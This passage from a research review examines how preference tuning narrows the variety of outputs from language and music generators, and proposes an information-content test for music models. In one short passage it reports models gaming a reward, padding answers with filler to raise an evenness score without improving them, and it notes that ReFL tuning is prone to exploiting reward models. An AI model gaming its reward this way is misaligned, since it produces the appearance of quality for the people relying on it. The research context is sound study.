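To keep outputs more varied, Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and give entropy more weight. They tested this on two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. A model tuned with ordinary DPO often reused the same doctor's name and the same relationship. A model tuned with their version varied both, and it produced fewer garbled words than the DPO model did at a higher sampling temperature. The result supports their view that the objective causes part of the loss of diversity, because they changed the balance within the penalty.

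GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the same optimum more generally. They call a solution multimodal if every high-reward output has a high probability, and show that common settings prevent this in two ways. If rewards differ slightly, a small β puts nearly all the probability on the output with the highest reward. If rewards are equal, tuning keeps the ratio of the outputs' probabilities the same as in the base model, so a high-reward but rare output stays rare at any β.

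A popular explanation for the loss of diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. Tuning can be described as minimising a "reverse" KL divergence from the best possible model, the target, which penalises probability in the wrong places more than omissions. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to this, because a model can do well by covering only some of the target's peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a flexible enough network can match all the peaks with either direction of the divergence, so the shape of the target matters more. Both explanations could hold for a network that falls short of its target.

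As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes, more preference data would not remove typicality bias or the concentration built into the objective, because neither comes from a shortage of examples.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the optimum is not the whole explanation. They trained a language model to output either 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With equal rewards, the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so any run that settled on 2 must have done so because of the training process.

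Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a process that could do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an output influences training in proportion to how often the model produces it. In their simplified model, the ratio between two outputs changes at the rate

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁A₁ − p₂A₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the outputs' current probabilities, and A is the amount by which an output's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose tunes 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.5 and both have A = 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so tune 1 pulls further ahead although both are equally good. Its larger share then gives it a still larger advantage.

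Tuning with a KL penalty need not lead to collapse, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their equation covers reward alone. The penalty pulls the model back towards the base model, and the optimum of the combined objective keeps equally rewarded tunes in the same ratio as in the base model. The feedback can still move a run away from that optimum before training ends. In one of their tests, a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled mainly on one region even with an added incentive to explore. Dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome restored all four. Applying this correction to music would require grouping similar pieces, because exact repeats are rare.

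Each of these mechanisms would usually lower the IC of a piece given the tuned model's other outputs, so that measurement alone cannot identify the cause. Other measurements could help:

| Explanation | Pieces that gain probability | IC under a corpus-trained model | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Those the base model already favours | Falls if the base model's habits match the corpus | Common pieces gain even when listeners rate rare ones equally good |
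| Majority amplification | Those most raters prefer | Can rise or fall | Small majorities among raters become large majorities in the output |
| A single peak in the objective | Those with the highest reward, allowing for base probability | Can rise or fall | Output narrows as β shrinks, and equally rewarded pieces keep their base ratio |
| Feedback during training | Those slightly ahead early on | Can rise or fall | Repeated runs settle on different pieces |

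The first three explanations share one formula and can operate together. To test for the fourth, researchers could tune the same base model several times with different random seeds, train an expectation model on one version's outputs and use it to score the others' outputs. If all the versions tend to produce the same kinds of piece, IC will be low for all of them. If feedback has led them to produce different kinds, each version's pieces will be easier to predict from its own other pieces than from another version's.

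### A preference for the typical or for the middle

Some listening experiments found that people prefer moderately surprising music. A reward based on this inverted-U preference would affect IC differently from one that favours typical pieces.

Suppose the base model's pieces have a mean IC of 3 bits per note, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across pieces, and the values follow a bell curve. Let β be 0.04. One reward subtracts 0.06 for each additional bit per note. The other follows an inverted U with its peak at 2.5 bits, and subtracts 0.24 times the squared distance from the peak. The optimum formula gives these results:

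| | Mean IC (bits per note) | Standard deviation across pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Reward for low IC | 2.63 | 0.50 |
| Inverted U, peak at 2.5 | 2.63 | 0.25 |
| Inverted U, peak at 3.5 | 3.38 | 0.25 |

The first two rewards lower the mean by the same amount, but only the inverted U narrows the spread. It removes the most predictable pieces as well as the most surprising, whereas a reward for low IC moves the whole distribution down. The last row shows that an inverted U can also raise mean IC if listeners want more surprise than the base model usually provides.

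The contrast is less clear when IC is already close to its minimum. In the earlier example with four tunes, squaring the probabilities reduces the standard deviation of IC from 0.83 to 0.64 bits. No tune there can have less than 1 bit, so the outputs cluster near that minimum. A narrower spread therefore suggests an inverted U only when the base model's pieces have room to become more predictable.

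### The pattern in language models

Language models provide the best available check on these predictions. Yang and colleagues found that tuning reduced the branching factor (the effective number of options per token) most sharply at the start of a response, as the example of the two openings suggests. To test whether a few early words could account for much of the narrowing, they let a base model write but had a smaller tuned model supply the next word whenever the base model's most likely choice had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. Tuning may therefore steer a model into predictable continuations that the base model could already produce. A musical version of the test would give a base model the opening bars of a tuned model's pieces and measure the entropy of what it writes next.

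Even without tuning, a model's predictions tend to become more certain as it continues its own output. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again in both base and tuned models. Comparisons of base and tuned music should therefore use the same positions in the piece, such as the first eight bars of each.

Preference tuning accounts for only part of the total reduction, and its share varies. In one set of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then cut it to 2.17, a loss of only about 0.1 bits per token. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest outputs preserved more options.

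Nik Khah and Bahreini ran the text experiment closest to scoring music with an independent expectation model. They had the model from each training stage write 20 short stories for each of ten prompts, then measured the IC of every story with the base model of the other family. They also subtracted each story's IC under its own family's base model from its IC under that family's final model. A negative difference means that training made stories of that kind more predictable within the family.

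| Writer | Change in IC under the unrelated model | IC under own final model minus IC under own base model (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | – | +0.63 |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.17 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −7.0% | −0.82 |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.35 |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | −0.20 |
| Zephyr after DPO | −24.0% | −0.47 |

The stories became more predictable to the unrelated model during supervised fine-tuning, but DPO did not make them any more predictable. Within each family, however, DPO continued to shift the writing towards text to which the final model assigns high probability. Part of this shift is automatic for Zephyr, because its DPO model is also its final model and therefore scored its own stories. OLMo-2 had a further training stage after DPO, so neither of the two models that scored its DPO stories had written them.

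Yang and colleagues attribute a 20.5% reduction in branching factor to DPO in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model writing stories, whereas the first column alone suggests that DPO had no effect on variety. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts. Both results are consistent with the split of mean IC into entropy and a KL term, because DPO could have reduced entropy while moving the stories away from the unrelated model's predictions, with the two effects cancelling out.

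Nik Khah and Bahreini also had to correct for the high IC of opening tokens, which inflates the average for short texts. One OLMo-2 output, the single word "Silence", scored about 9 bits per token. They placed the writing prompt before each story to give the scoring model the missing context, and averaged IC over the story alone. Most music expectation models cannot take a text prompt as input, so this correction would not work for them.

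### When surprisal becomes part of the target

Some developers now build surprisal into tuning. To keep good but rare outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues choose one high-reward output as an anchor. They give every other output above a quality threshold the anchor's reward, plus β times the difference between its IC and the anchor's under the base model. This exactly offsets the higher probability the base model gives to common outputs, so the optimal tuned model gives all outputs above the threshold the same probability. With this change, many runs in the experiment with 1 and 2 produced both answers about equally often.

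On open-ended questions, the new method increased the number of distinct kinds of answer but not the diversity measured by embeddings. The base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer, ordinary GRPO 3.96, and the two versions of the new method 4.14 and 4.62. Embedding diversity was 0.220 for the base model, 0.193 for GRPO, and 0.186 and 0.193 for the two versions of the new method.

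Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, use the evenness of surprisal instead of its level. Their starting point is the theory that people prefer to spread information evenly through what they say. Long texts often move between dense and light passages, however, so Li and Xu allow large differences across a response and penalise abrupt changes from token to token. Apart from a scaling constant, their reward is

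m × S − (1 − m) × D,

where S is the standard deviation of IC within the response, D is the average size of the second differences, and m sets the balance. The best results came with m = 0.25.

The sequences below show how the reward works.

| IC of successive tokens | S | D | Reward with m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2, 5, 2, 5 | 1.50 | 6 | −4.13 |

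A steady climb scores slightly better than a flat line, and a zigzag scores far worse. Training adjusts the model's probabilities so that the response people preferred scores higher than the one they rejected. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained with SimPO, an established method related to DPO, with each method doing better on two of four benchmark comparisons.

Li and Xu also found signs that models could exploit the measure. With m = 1, only S counts, and tuning cut a Mistral model's average response from 1,500 tokens to 812. When they reversed the sign, so that a small S earned more reward, the average rose to 7,221. Long stretches of filler reduce the standard deviation without improving the answer. Both tuned versions won fewer comparisons than the original model.

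If a music developer adopted such a reward, smoother IC curves in the tuned model's output would mainly show that the training had worked. They would no longer be independent evidence about what listeners prefer or how tuning affects music in general. The curves might not reflect a change in the music at all. Li and Xu calculate IC from the probabilities of the model they are training, so the model can earn a higher reward by changing its predictions for the same sequence of notes.

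Researchers could separate these effects by scoring the outputs with an expectation model that was not used in the tuning. They would also need a measure that the reward did not target, such as each piece's information content given the other outputs. A reward for smoothness within each piece does not directly limit how similar the pieces are to each other.

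## What has been observed in preference-tuned music models

*SMART*, the 2025 experiment that tuned a piano generator towards an automatic rating, gives the fullest published account of how preference tuning changes the notes a model writes. Its evidence about variety is more limited, and most other reports on tuned music models do not measure variety.

### A piano model tuned for enjoyment

The base model was a small four-layer transformer trained on piano parts from a collection of 216,850 files. It generated MIDI, a format that records which keys a player presses, when and how hard. The reward was the "content enjoyment" score, one of four scores returned by Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a network trained on people's ratings of ten-second audio clips. The network takes audio as input, so a program first played each generated piece on a sampled Yamaha piano.

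In each of 200 rounds, the model received eight prompts, each with a random tempo and time signature, and generated eight pieces per prompt. For each piece, GRPO subtracted the average score of the pieces for the same prompt and divided by their standard deviation. It then made the pieces with above-average scores more probable. The run used a β of 0.04 and took 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

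The team then generated 1,000 pieces from each model, using the same random prompts, and compared simple features of the notes.

| Feature | Change after tuning |
|---|---|
| Number of notes | Concentrated around 70, with no more near-empty pieces |
| Polyphony (several notes at once) | More common |
| Beats without a new note | Almost gone |
| Pitch range within a piece | Wider |
| Register | More low notes |
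| Notes outside the best-fitting scale | More pieces with many of them, which suggests more chromaticism |
| Loudness | Softer overall, with a wider range within each piece |

Not all of these changes made the pieces more alike. Length and density became more uniform, but each piece covered more of the keyboard and more levels of loudness. Some of the variety that was lost had been unwelcome, since the base model sometimes wrote only a few notes or nothing audible. A second run, with prompts taken from the training music, produced similar changes, so the random tempos and time signatures did not cause them.

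Fourteen people from a computer science department rated clips of about ten seconds for enjoyment, from 1 to 10. The team removed eight ratings of silent clips, leaving 399. The base model averaged 4.08, and the tuned model averaged 1.22 points more (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). The gain varied between listeners, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The group was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests that the notes improved along with the automatic score.

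The automatic score is a rough guide to enjoyment. The average enjoyment score for the same ten pieces ranged from 5.35 to 6.60 across five different sets of piano samples. The tuned model's pieces also often scored higher than recordings by professional pianists, which *SMART* treats as a limitation of the scoring network. The network scores only ten seconds of audio at a time, so it cannot reward a theme that returns after a minute.

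### When the tuning went further

Two long runs each lasted 1,000 rounds. One kept the KL penalty, while the more extreme stress test removed it by setting β to zero. With each increase in pressure, the automatic score rose and the averaged piano rolls, taken from the first 16 beats of each piece, showed more distinct patterns.

GRPO's scaling may help explain why longer tuning narrowed the output. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores has the same effect as multiplying the penalty weight β by that standard deviation. If the eight scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02, and if the standard deviation later shrinks to 0.1, it acts like 0.004. The penalty therefore weakens as the scores converge, and small differences between pieces keep driving the training. This follows from the formula, but *SMART* does not test it.

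Sharp patterns in an averaged piano roll are good evidence of convergence, because they appear only when many pieces have the same notes at the same times. A blurred average is much less informative. Suppose two generators produce tunes of eight notes, each either C or G. In the first, each note is set by a separate coin toss, so there are 256 possible tunes and the entropy is 8 bits. In the second, one coin toss sets all eight notes to C or all eight to G, so the entropy is 1 bit. The averaged piano rolls are identical, because at every beat half the tunes have C and half have G.

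An expectation model trained on the other outputs would distinguish the two generators. Each note from the first generator would have an IC of about 1 bit. The opening note from the second would also have an IC of about 1 bit, but the later notes would have almost none.

*SMART* reports no diversity metric for the model tuned for 200 rounds or for the more aggressive runs. The omission matters most for the 200-round model, which is the one that people heard and liked. The experiment shows that enough optimisation towards a learned rating can make a music generator's outputs converge, but it does not show how much variety the 200-round model lost.

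### A prediction about information content

The changes in the notes could move two expectation measures in opposite directions. Wider ranges and more chromatic notes should make a piece harder to predict for a model trained on ordinary tonal music. If the pieces also share more material, each should become easier to predict from the others.

As a rough illustration, suppose an expectation model gives 90% of its probability to the seven notes of the key and 10% to the other five, divided equally within each group. A note in the key then has an IC of 2.96 bits, and a note outside it 5.64 bits. If tuning raises the share of notes outside the key from 5% to 15%, mean IC rises by 0.27 bits per note. Suppose also that the tuned model produces only 16 different pieces of 70 notes each, all equally often. Its entropy is then 4 bits per piece, or less than 0.06 bits per note. With enough outputs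 to learn from, IC given the other outputs would fall close to that figure.

A researcher who measured only the first quantity could mistake the change for a gain in variety. The prediction is untested, and its first half is less certain because tuning also filled in pauses and added chords, which could make the timing more regular and some of the added notes easier to guess. To test it, researchers would need an expectation model that can handle several notes at once, and they should report pitch and timing separately.

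### User preferences in MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues tuned one version of MusicRL, their 2024 system, first on automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the prompt, then on 300,000 comparisons made by users. Raters preferred this version to the base model in 87% of trials, excluding ties.

The team estimates that over-optimising the user preference score took fewer than 2,000 training steps, compared with around 10,000 for the other two scores. Over-optimising it could sharply reduce how well the music matched the prompt. The team chose when to stop training by checking the scores and listening to the results, so the published versions predate the worst of the damage.

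Cideron and colleagues plotted each model's scores against its KL divergence from the starting model to track how far it had moved. KL divergence cannot show whether variety fell, because it can be large both when a model writes a different but equally varied repertoire and when it settles on a few pieces. The generator's own next-event probabilities could have helped to distinguish these cases.

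Variety influenced one decision, the choice of sampling temperature. The team set it by ear to balance quality and diversity in the base model's output. They used the same temperature for the tuned models, but the main results do not include a check on whether the balance had shifted.

### Closeness to the average in NotaGen

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned NotaGen, a generator of classical sheet music, without any human ratings. They first trained it on 1.6 million scores, then fine-tuned it on 8,948 classical pieces labelled by period, composer and type of ensemble. A prompt might ask for Baroque keyboard music by Bach.

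CLaMP-DPO rewards generated pieces for being close to the average human piece for the same prompt. A separate network, CLaMP 2, turns each musical score into an embedding. For each prompt, the method averages the embeddings of the human pieces and calculates the cosine similarity between that average and the embedding of each of about 100 generated pieces. The top tenth become preferred examples for DPO, and the bottom tenth become rejected ones. This process was repeated three times, with new pieces generated each time.

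| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Human pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human average | 0.570 | 0.674 | 0.708 | 0.730 | 0.792 |
| Matches the requested period | 84.7% | 92.1% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Matches the requested ensemble | 78.5% | 87.8% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Perplexity | 1.215 | 1.234 | 1.261 | 1.288 | – |

Music students and others from music colleges also preferred the tuned model's pieces. Listeners judged two other generators, MuPT and MET, more favourably after the same procedure.

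Rewarding closeness to an average puts some pressure on the pieces to resemble one another. If a large set of pieces has an average cosine similarity of c to a fixed point, the average similarity between the pieces is at least c². Tuning raised this lower bound within a prompt from about 0.32 to 0.53. For the human pieces it is about 0.63, so the rise may partly reflect the removal of pieces in the wrong style. The actual similarity could be higher than the bound, since a generator that kept writing the same piece could also score 0.730, although its outputs would have a similarity of 1. Wang and colleagues report no measure that would distinguish such a generator from one that writes varied pieces.

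They describe the DPO penalty as a way to limit drift and ensure diversity. However, each round started from the previous round's model and penalised movement away from that model, not the original. In the ideal case with a fixed reward, three rounds at their β of 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at 0.033, so the β for a single round understates the total pressure to move away from the original model.

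The perplexity figures come closest to an expectation measure. Converted to mean IC, they rose from 0.28 to 0.37 bits per predicted symbol over the three rounds. Listeners preferred the version with the higher perplexity, so Wang and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be a poor guide to musical quality. They do not say which pieces they used to calculate perplexity. If they used the same human scores each time, the entropy of the test music was constant and the whole rise came from the KL term. Tuning would then have moved the generator away from the human distribution, even as its pieces moved towards the human average. The rise would not show how varied those pieces were.

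### Rewarding a whole set in DRAGON

Most preference tuning scores one piece at a time, but diversity here means variation across pieces. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can also reward a property of a whole set, and applies it to a diffusion model that produces 32-second instrumental recordings.

Before each training step, the model generates two batches of music. The program keeps the batch with the better overall score as the positive set and the other as the negative set. It then goes through the pieces in turn, swapping one from each set whenever the swap improves the positive set. Training moves the model towards the positive set and away from the negative one. A piece can therefore be in the positive set because it adds something the rest of the set lacks, even if it would not score well alone.

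The team compared 20 rewards, including two that used the Fréchet distance. One compared each song separately with the reference, treating the song's short segments as a set, and the other compared a whole batch with the reference. The team measured diversity with the Vendi Score on 2,185 outputs, one per test prompt.

| Reward | Change in Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| Fréchet distance for each song (average) | −17.7% |
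| Fréchet distance for the whole batch (average) | −3.2% |
| Vendi Score itself | +40.84% |

The difference between the first two rows makes sense, because a batch can match a reference set of half slow and half fast songs by containing both kinds. When each song must match the whole set alone, every song has the same target, and the safest choice may be a tempo in between. Bai and colleagues report that tuning on whole batches also preserved more diversity than tuning on a predictor of human ratings, which again scores each piece separately.

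People can prefer music from a model tuned with a reward that tends to reduce variety. In a blind test with 21 raters, one of the models tuned song by song won 61.0% of comparisons with the base model, and the model tuned on predicted human ratings won 60.2%. The raters heard matched five-second clips in pairs, so they had little chance to notice how similar each model's pieces were to one another.

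Rewarding the Vendi Score alone distorted the music and reduced its predicted appeal. When each step used either that reward or predicted human ratings, chosen at random, both scores improved. This is the best evidence that tuning can increase diversity and quality together, although both scores were also used as rewards. An expectation model not used in training could show whether the extra diversity includes new melodies and harmonies or mainly new sounds.

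The experiment also generated only one output per prompt, so it cannot show how similar outputs for the same prompt are. Its Vendi Score used CLAP embeddings, which may miss when a melody is reused in a different arrangement. To measure IC, researchers would need to transcribe the recordings or use an audio expectation model.

### A commercial-scale system

The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* describes a much larger system but gives little information about the variety of its output. The model has nearly 25 billion parameters, was trained on more than six million hours of songs and can produce songs up to five minutes long. After DPO, its developers used ReFL, which adjusts the generator directly to raise the reward models' scores.

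According to the report, DPO is better suited to a song's overall structure. ReFL works only in the last, low-noise stages of generation, so it mostly refines details and is more prone to exploiting flaws in the reward models. If that is right, the two steps could make songs alike in different ways. A note-based expectation model might detect convergence in form or melody after DPO, but it would probably miss a shared vocal sound or mix introduced by ReFL.

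The developers compared the finished model with rival systems on 200 test cases. It led on most measures, including their own musicality score, where it scored 5.49 out of 10 and the best competitor scored 4.31. They also report fewer errors in the sung lyrics. They do not compare the model before and after preference tuning. They also do not measure diversity, and a high average score could come from songs in many styles or from songs that all follow one formula.

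### Whether alignment preserves diversity

In their 2025 survey of the field, Herremans and Roy conclude that preference alignment improves quality and relevance "while preserving diversity". They also cite the success of MusicRL and of DiffRhythm+, a song generator tuned with DPO, as evidence that DPO can maintain diversity. They give no diversity measurements for either claim, and MusicRL used reinforcement learning, not DPO.

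The claim is too strong as a general rule. In the *SMART* stress tests, tuning visibly reduced variety, and in *DRAGON* the loss depended on what the reward measured. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that developers can preserve or increase some kinds of diversity if they reward them or stop tuning early enough. Stopping early is less certain to work, because nobody has reported how much variety the moderately tuned models kept.

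The listener preference tests of MusicRL, NotaGen and DRAGON cannot show whether a tuned model's outputs for the same prompt are too similar, because people compared only one clip from each of two models per prompt. A tuned model could produce nearly the same piece every time it received a prompt and still win every comparison. To detect this, raters would need to hear several of a model's outputs for the same prompt and judge them as a set.

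*MADLIBS* did not isolate preference tuning either. The more detailed evidence from language models is a good reason to look for the same effect in music, but researchers cannot use figures from those models to estimate its size in music.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have scored a base music model and its preference-tuned version with IDyOM or any other independent expectation model. The closest substitute is NotaGen's perplexity figures, but these come from the generator itself, which changed with each round of tuning.

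The material for a direct test is available. The *NotaGen* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers the weights of the 516-million-parameter version after initial training, after fine-tuning on classical scores and after three rounds of CLaMP-DPO. The last two versions have the same design and accept the same prompts, and differ mainly in the CLaMP-DPO tuning. An early file list on the site gives the licence as MIT, which allows free reuse, and includes a version saved after the first round.

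NotaGen-X, a later release on the same page, is a poor substitute because its developers added a training stage, changed how they transposed the music during fine-tuning and then repeated much of the process. Comparing it with the original fine-tuned model would mix the effects of all these changes.

NotaGen writes notes as text, so researchers would not have to transcribe audio. Much of its music has several voices, but they could extract one line, such as the first violin part in string quartets, and score it with IDyOM. The main drawback is that NotaGen's reward favours closeness to an average human piece, and tuning on people's choices could affect variety differently.

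Rebuilding *SMART* would complement that test, because its reward comes from a network trained on human ratings. The base model is small and the tuning takes less than an hour, so researchers could repeat the tuning many times with different values of β and random seeds. They could then check whether variety had already fallen at the setting listeners liked, or fell only with further tuning.

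## Running the comparison and reading the result

Researchers could run the missing test with existing tools. The procedure proposed here combines methods that others have used separately on text and music. It works with any generator that outputs notes, such as NotaGen or a rebuilt *SMART*.

### Generating matched sets

Every model should receive the same prompts, use the same temperature and maximum length, and produce the same number of outputs per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues used 16 outputs for each of about 500 prompts, which is a workable template. *SMART* compared note features using one piece per prompt from each model, which can reveal sameness across prompts but not among outputs for the same prompt.

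Three hundred prompts with 16 outputs each would give 4,800 pieces per model. The number of prompts matters more than the number of pieces, because extra outputs per prompt reduce the noise from random draws but not from the choice of prompts (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Having few prompts also makes confidence intervals harder to trust, since the usual formulas become unreliable below a few hundred data points, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

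Sampling settings need particular care because they directly change how varied the output is. Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2023), in *Exploring Sampling Techniques for Generating Melodies with a Transformer Language Model*, trained a network on Irish folk tunes and sampled from it with two methods that discard some options at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable options until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Typical sampling keeps the options whose IC is closest to the entropy. As the threshold fell from 1.0 to 0.4, mean IC fell and the bars within each piece became more alike, although the network had not changed.

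The main comparison should therefore use a temperature of 1 and discard nothing. A second set, generated with the settings users normally get, would show how much variety reaches listeners. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, because this changes the behaviour under study.

The tuned models should cover several values of β and several stages of training. Rebuilding *SMART* with five values of β, three random seeds and 1,000 rounds per run would take about 62 hours on one graphics card, if each round took as long as in the original. *SMART* lowered its learning rate steadily to zero over 200 rounds. Spreading the same decline over 1,000 rounds would make the learning rates in the first 200 add up to 1.8 times the original total, so the checkpoint at round 200 would not be equivalent to the published model. A constant learning rate would avoid this problem.

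### Extracting a melody

NotaGen's string quartets already have a separate first violin line, but piano music needs a method for extracting the melody. The best known is the skyline algorithm, which *Clarinet* (2022) describes. Whenever one or more notes start, the algorithm keeps the highest and cuts it short if it is still sounding when the next note starts. *Clarinet* criticises the method for discarding and shortening notes that may matter.

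Suppose a high E lasts for four beats above an accompaniment of C, G, E and G, one note per beat. The skyline algorithm keeps the high E on the first beat, then returns the lower G, E and G as melody. *SMART*'s tuned model wrote more simultaneous notes and fewer pauses. If notes from its accompaniments ended up in the extracted melody, IC given the other outputs could fall even if the tunes were as varied as before.

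*Symmetric Structure and Motivic Transformation in Melodies, Phrases, and Themes* (2026) describes three alternatives:

- drop notes that other voices mostly cover, then apply the skyline algorithm
- group the tracks by average pitch and apply it to the highest group
- apply it to the track with the most total entropy in pitch, interval and duration.

The study uses the pitch-based method throughout and the entropy-based one as a check. The entropy-based method is risky for measuring homogenisation because it selects the most varied track, which could hide a loss of variety. Neither method would work on *SMART*'s output, which merges all the piano tracks into one. A trained classifier could help there, such as the one in *BERT-like Pre-training for Symbolic Piano Music Classification Tasks* (2021), which labels each note in a piano piece as melody, bridge or accompaniment.

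Researchers should repeat the analysis with a second method. If the two methods give different results on whether variety fell, a polyphonic expectation model is safer than either.

### Training the expectation models

The first measurement is corpus IC, the mean IC under a long-term IDyOM model trained on human music in the requested styles. All versions of a tune should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, held-out human music looks too predictable and makes a poor baseline. Bjare and colleagues kept Irish tunes that shared a name in the same set.

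To measure sameness within a prompt, researchers need to train a model on 15 of the prompt's 16 outputs and test it on the remaining one, repeating this until each output has been tested. To measure sameness across prompts, they can divide the prompts into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this for each group. All the outputs from a prompt should stay in the same group. Every generator should supply the same number of training notes.

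The list of possible notes must also be the same for every generator. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) trained language models on the output of several text generators and tested them on real text, but could not compare the results because the vocabularies differed in size. IDyOM has the same problem when no context helps, because it then gives every possible note an equal probability. Each pitch has an IC of 4.3 bits if there are 20 possible pitches, and 5.9 bits if there are 60. A generator that used a narrow range of pitches would look more predictable for this reason alone.

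None of this requires much computing. Even with a maximum order of 15, GraphIDyOM would take about seven minutes, plus training time, to score 4,800 melodies of 50 notes at the speed Bono Rosselló measured.

Researchers should report both kinds of IC and their spread within and across pieces, along with at least two existing metrics, such as self-BLEU on intervals and mean embedding distance. To assess sameness within a prompt, they should calculate each measure separately for each prompt, then average the results across prompts.

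The whole procedure also needs a test on sets that should differ only by chance, such as two sets generated by the same base model with different random seeds. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, similarly compares sets of real texts with each other to measure how much they vary through sampling alone. A musical version would compare two random samples of human pieces.

### Resampling prompts, not notes

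Researchers can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement many times and recalculates the result each time. They should resample prompts rather than individual notes or pieces, because notes in the same piece depend on each other, as do pieces from the same prompt. Treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the size of this error:

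design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The design effect is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With 16 outputs of 50 notes, each prompt contributes 800 notes. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is about 41, and a bootstrap over notes would give an interval 6.4 times too narrow. Miller found a similar problem in real data. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the usual one.

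Since each prompt goes to both models, researchers can subtract the base score from the tuned score prompt by prompt. The standard error of the average difference is

√(SE_B² + SE_T² − 2 × c × SE_B × SE_T),

where SE_B and SE_T are the standard errors for the base and tuned models, and c is the correlation between their scores. If both standard errors are 0.12 bits and c is 0.6, the result is 0.11 bits instead of 0.17. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same item. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but useful for more complicated statistics, such as the Vendi Score.

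For IC given the other outputs, resampling the prompts before training the expectation models will put copies of some pieces in both the training set and the held-out set. The held-out copies will have almost no IC, so every generator will seem to have collapsed. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the scores first and then resampling the scores. For sameness across prompts, the interval will still be slightly too narrow, because it ignores how the expectation models would change with different prompts.

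### Three hypothetical tuned models

The figures below are invented. They show the mean IC of a base model and three tuned versions, in bits per note.

| Model | Corpus IC | IC given the other outputs | Difference | Compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | – |
| X | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Narrower and more conventional |
| Y | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Narrower but not more conventional |
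| Z | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | More conventional and only a little narrower |

Corpus IC alone would rank Y as the least homogenised of the four, ahead of even the base model, and would give X and Z the same score. IC given the other outputs shows that X and Y have lost far more variety than Z. Raising 2 to the power of this IC gives the effective number of options per note, which falls from about 7 in the base model to 5 in Z and 2 in X and Y.

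X might produce the same plain ballad repeatedly with small changes, and Y might do the same with a strange chromatic tune. Z might produce many different tunes that all stay close to familiar patterns.

"Conventional" here means that someone who knows the corpus would find the individual pieces easy to predict, not that the outputs as a whole resemble the corpus. Corpus IC is the entropy of the outputs plus their KL divergence from the corpus. IC given the other outputs is at least as large as the entropy, so the difference between the two columns is a lower bound on the KL divergence. For X, that divergence is at least 1.4 bits per note, because X leaves out most of what the corpus contains.

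Z's loss is smaller than the other two, but half a bit per note still adds up to 25 bits over a 50-note melody. With the paired standard error calculated above, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −0.7 to −0.3 bits per note, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Researchers have also made the mistake of relying on one number when evaluating generated text. One generator in the 2019 study had a perplexity of 51.39 under a model trained on real text, compared with 67.05 for real text, and the study concluded that the generator had collapsed. A generator like Z could also produce this difference of about 0.4 bits per word. As with the 400-token cycle, a measure of variety within each text can miss the problem. In *Open CDLM*, a mixture of repeated texts and randomly stitched ones had 25.3% lower perplexity than real text, but its entropy within texts was only 0.11% lower.

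### Varying the pressure

A difference in variety between a base and a tuned model does not show that optimisation pressure caused it. The evidence would be stronger if variety fell further as training continued or β shrank.

Language models provide a precedent. *SuperHF* (2023), which presents a method for tuning on human feedback, varied the KL penalty from 0 to 0.5. Without a penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. At 0.35, rewards were slightly lower and the answers were barely more alike than the base model's. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a penalty, diversity keeps declining during training.

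The temperature used to generate pieces during training should stay the same across these runs. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising it moderately increased the diversity of a language model's outputs, though changing the KL penalty had a larger effect.

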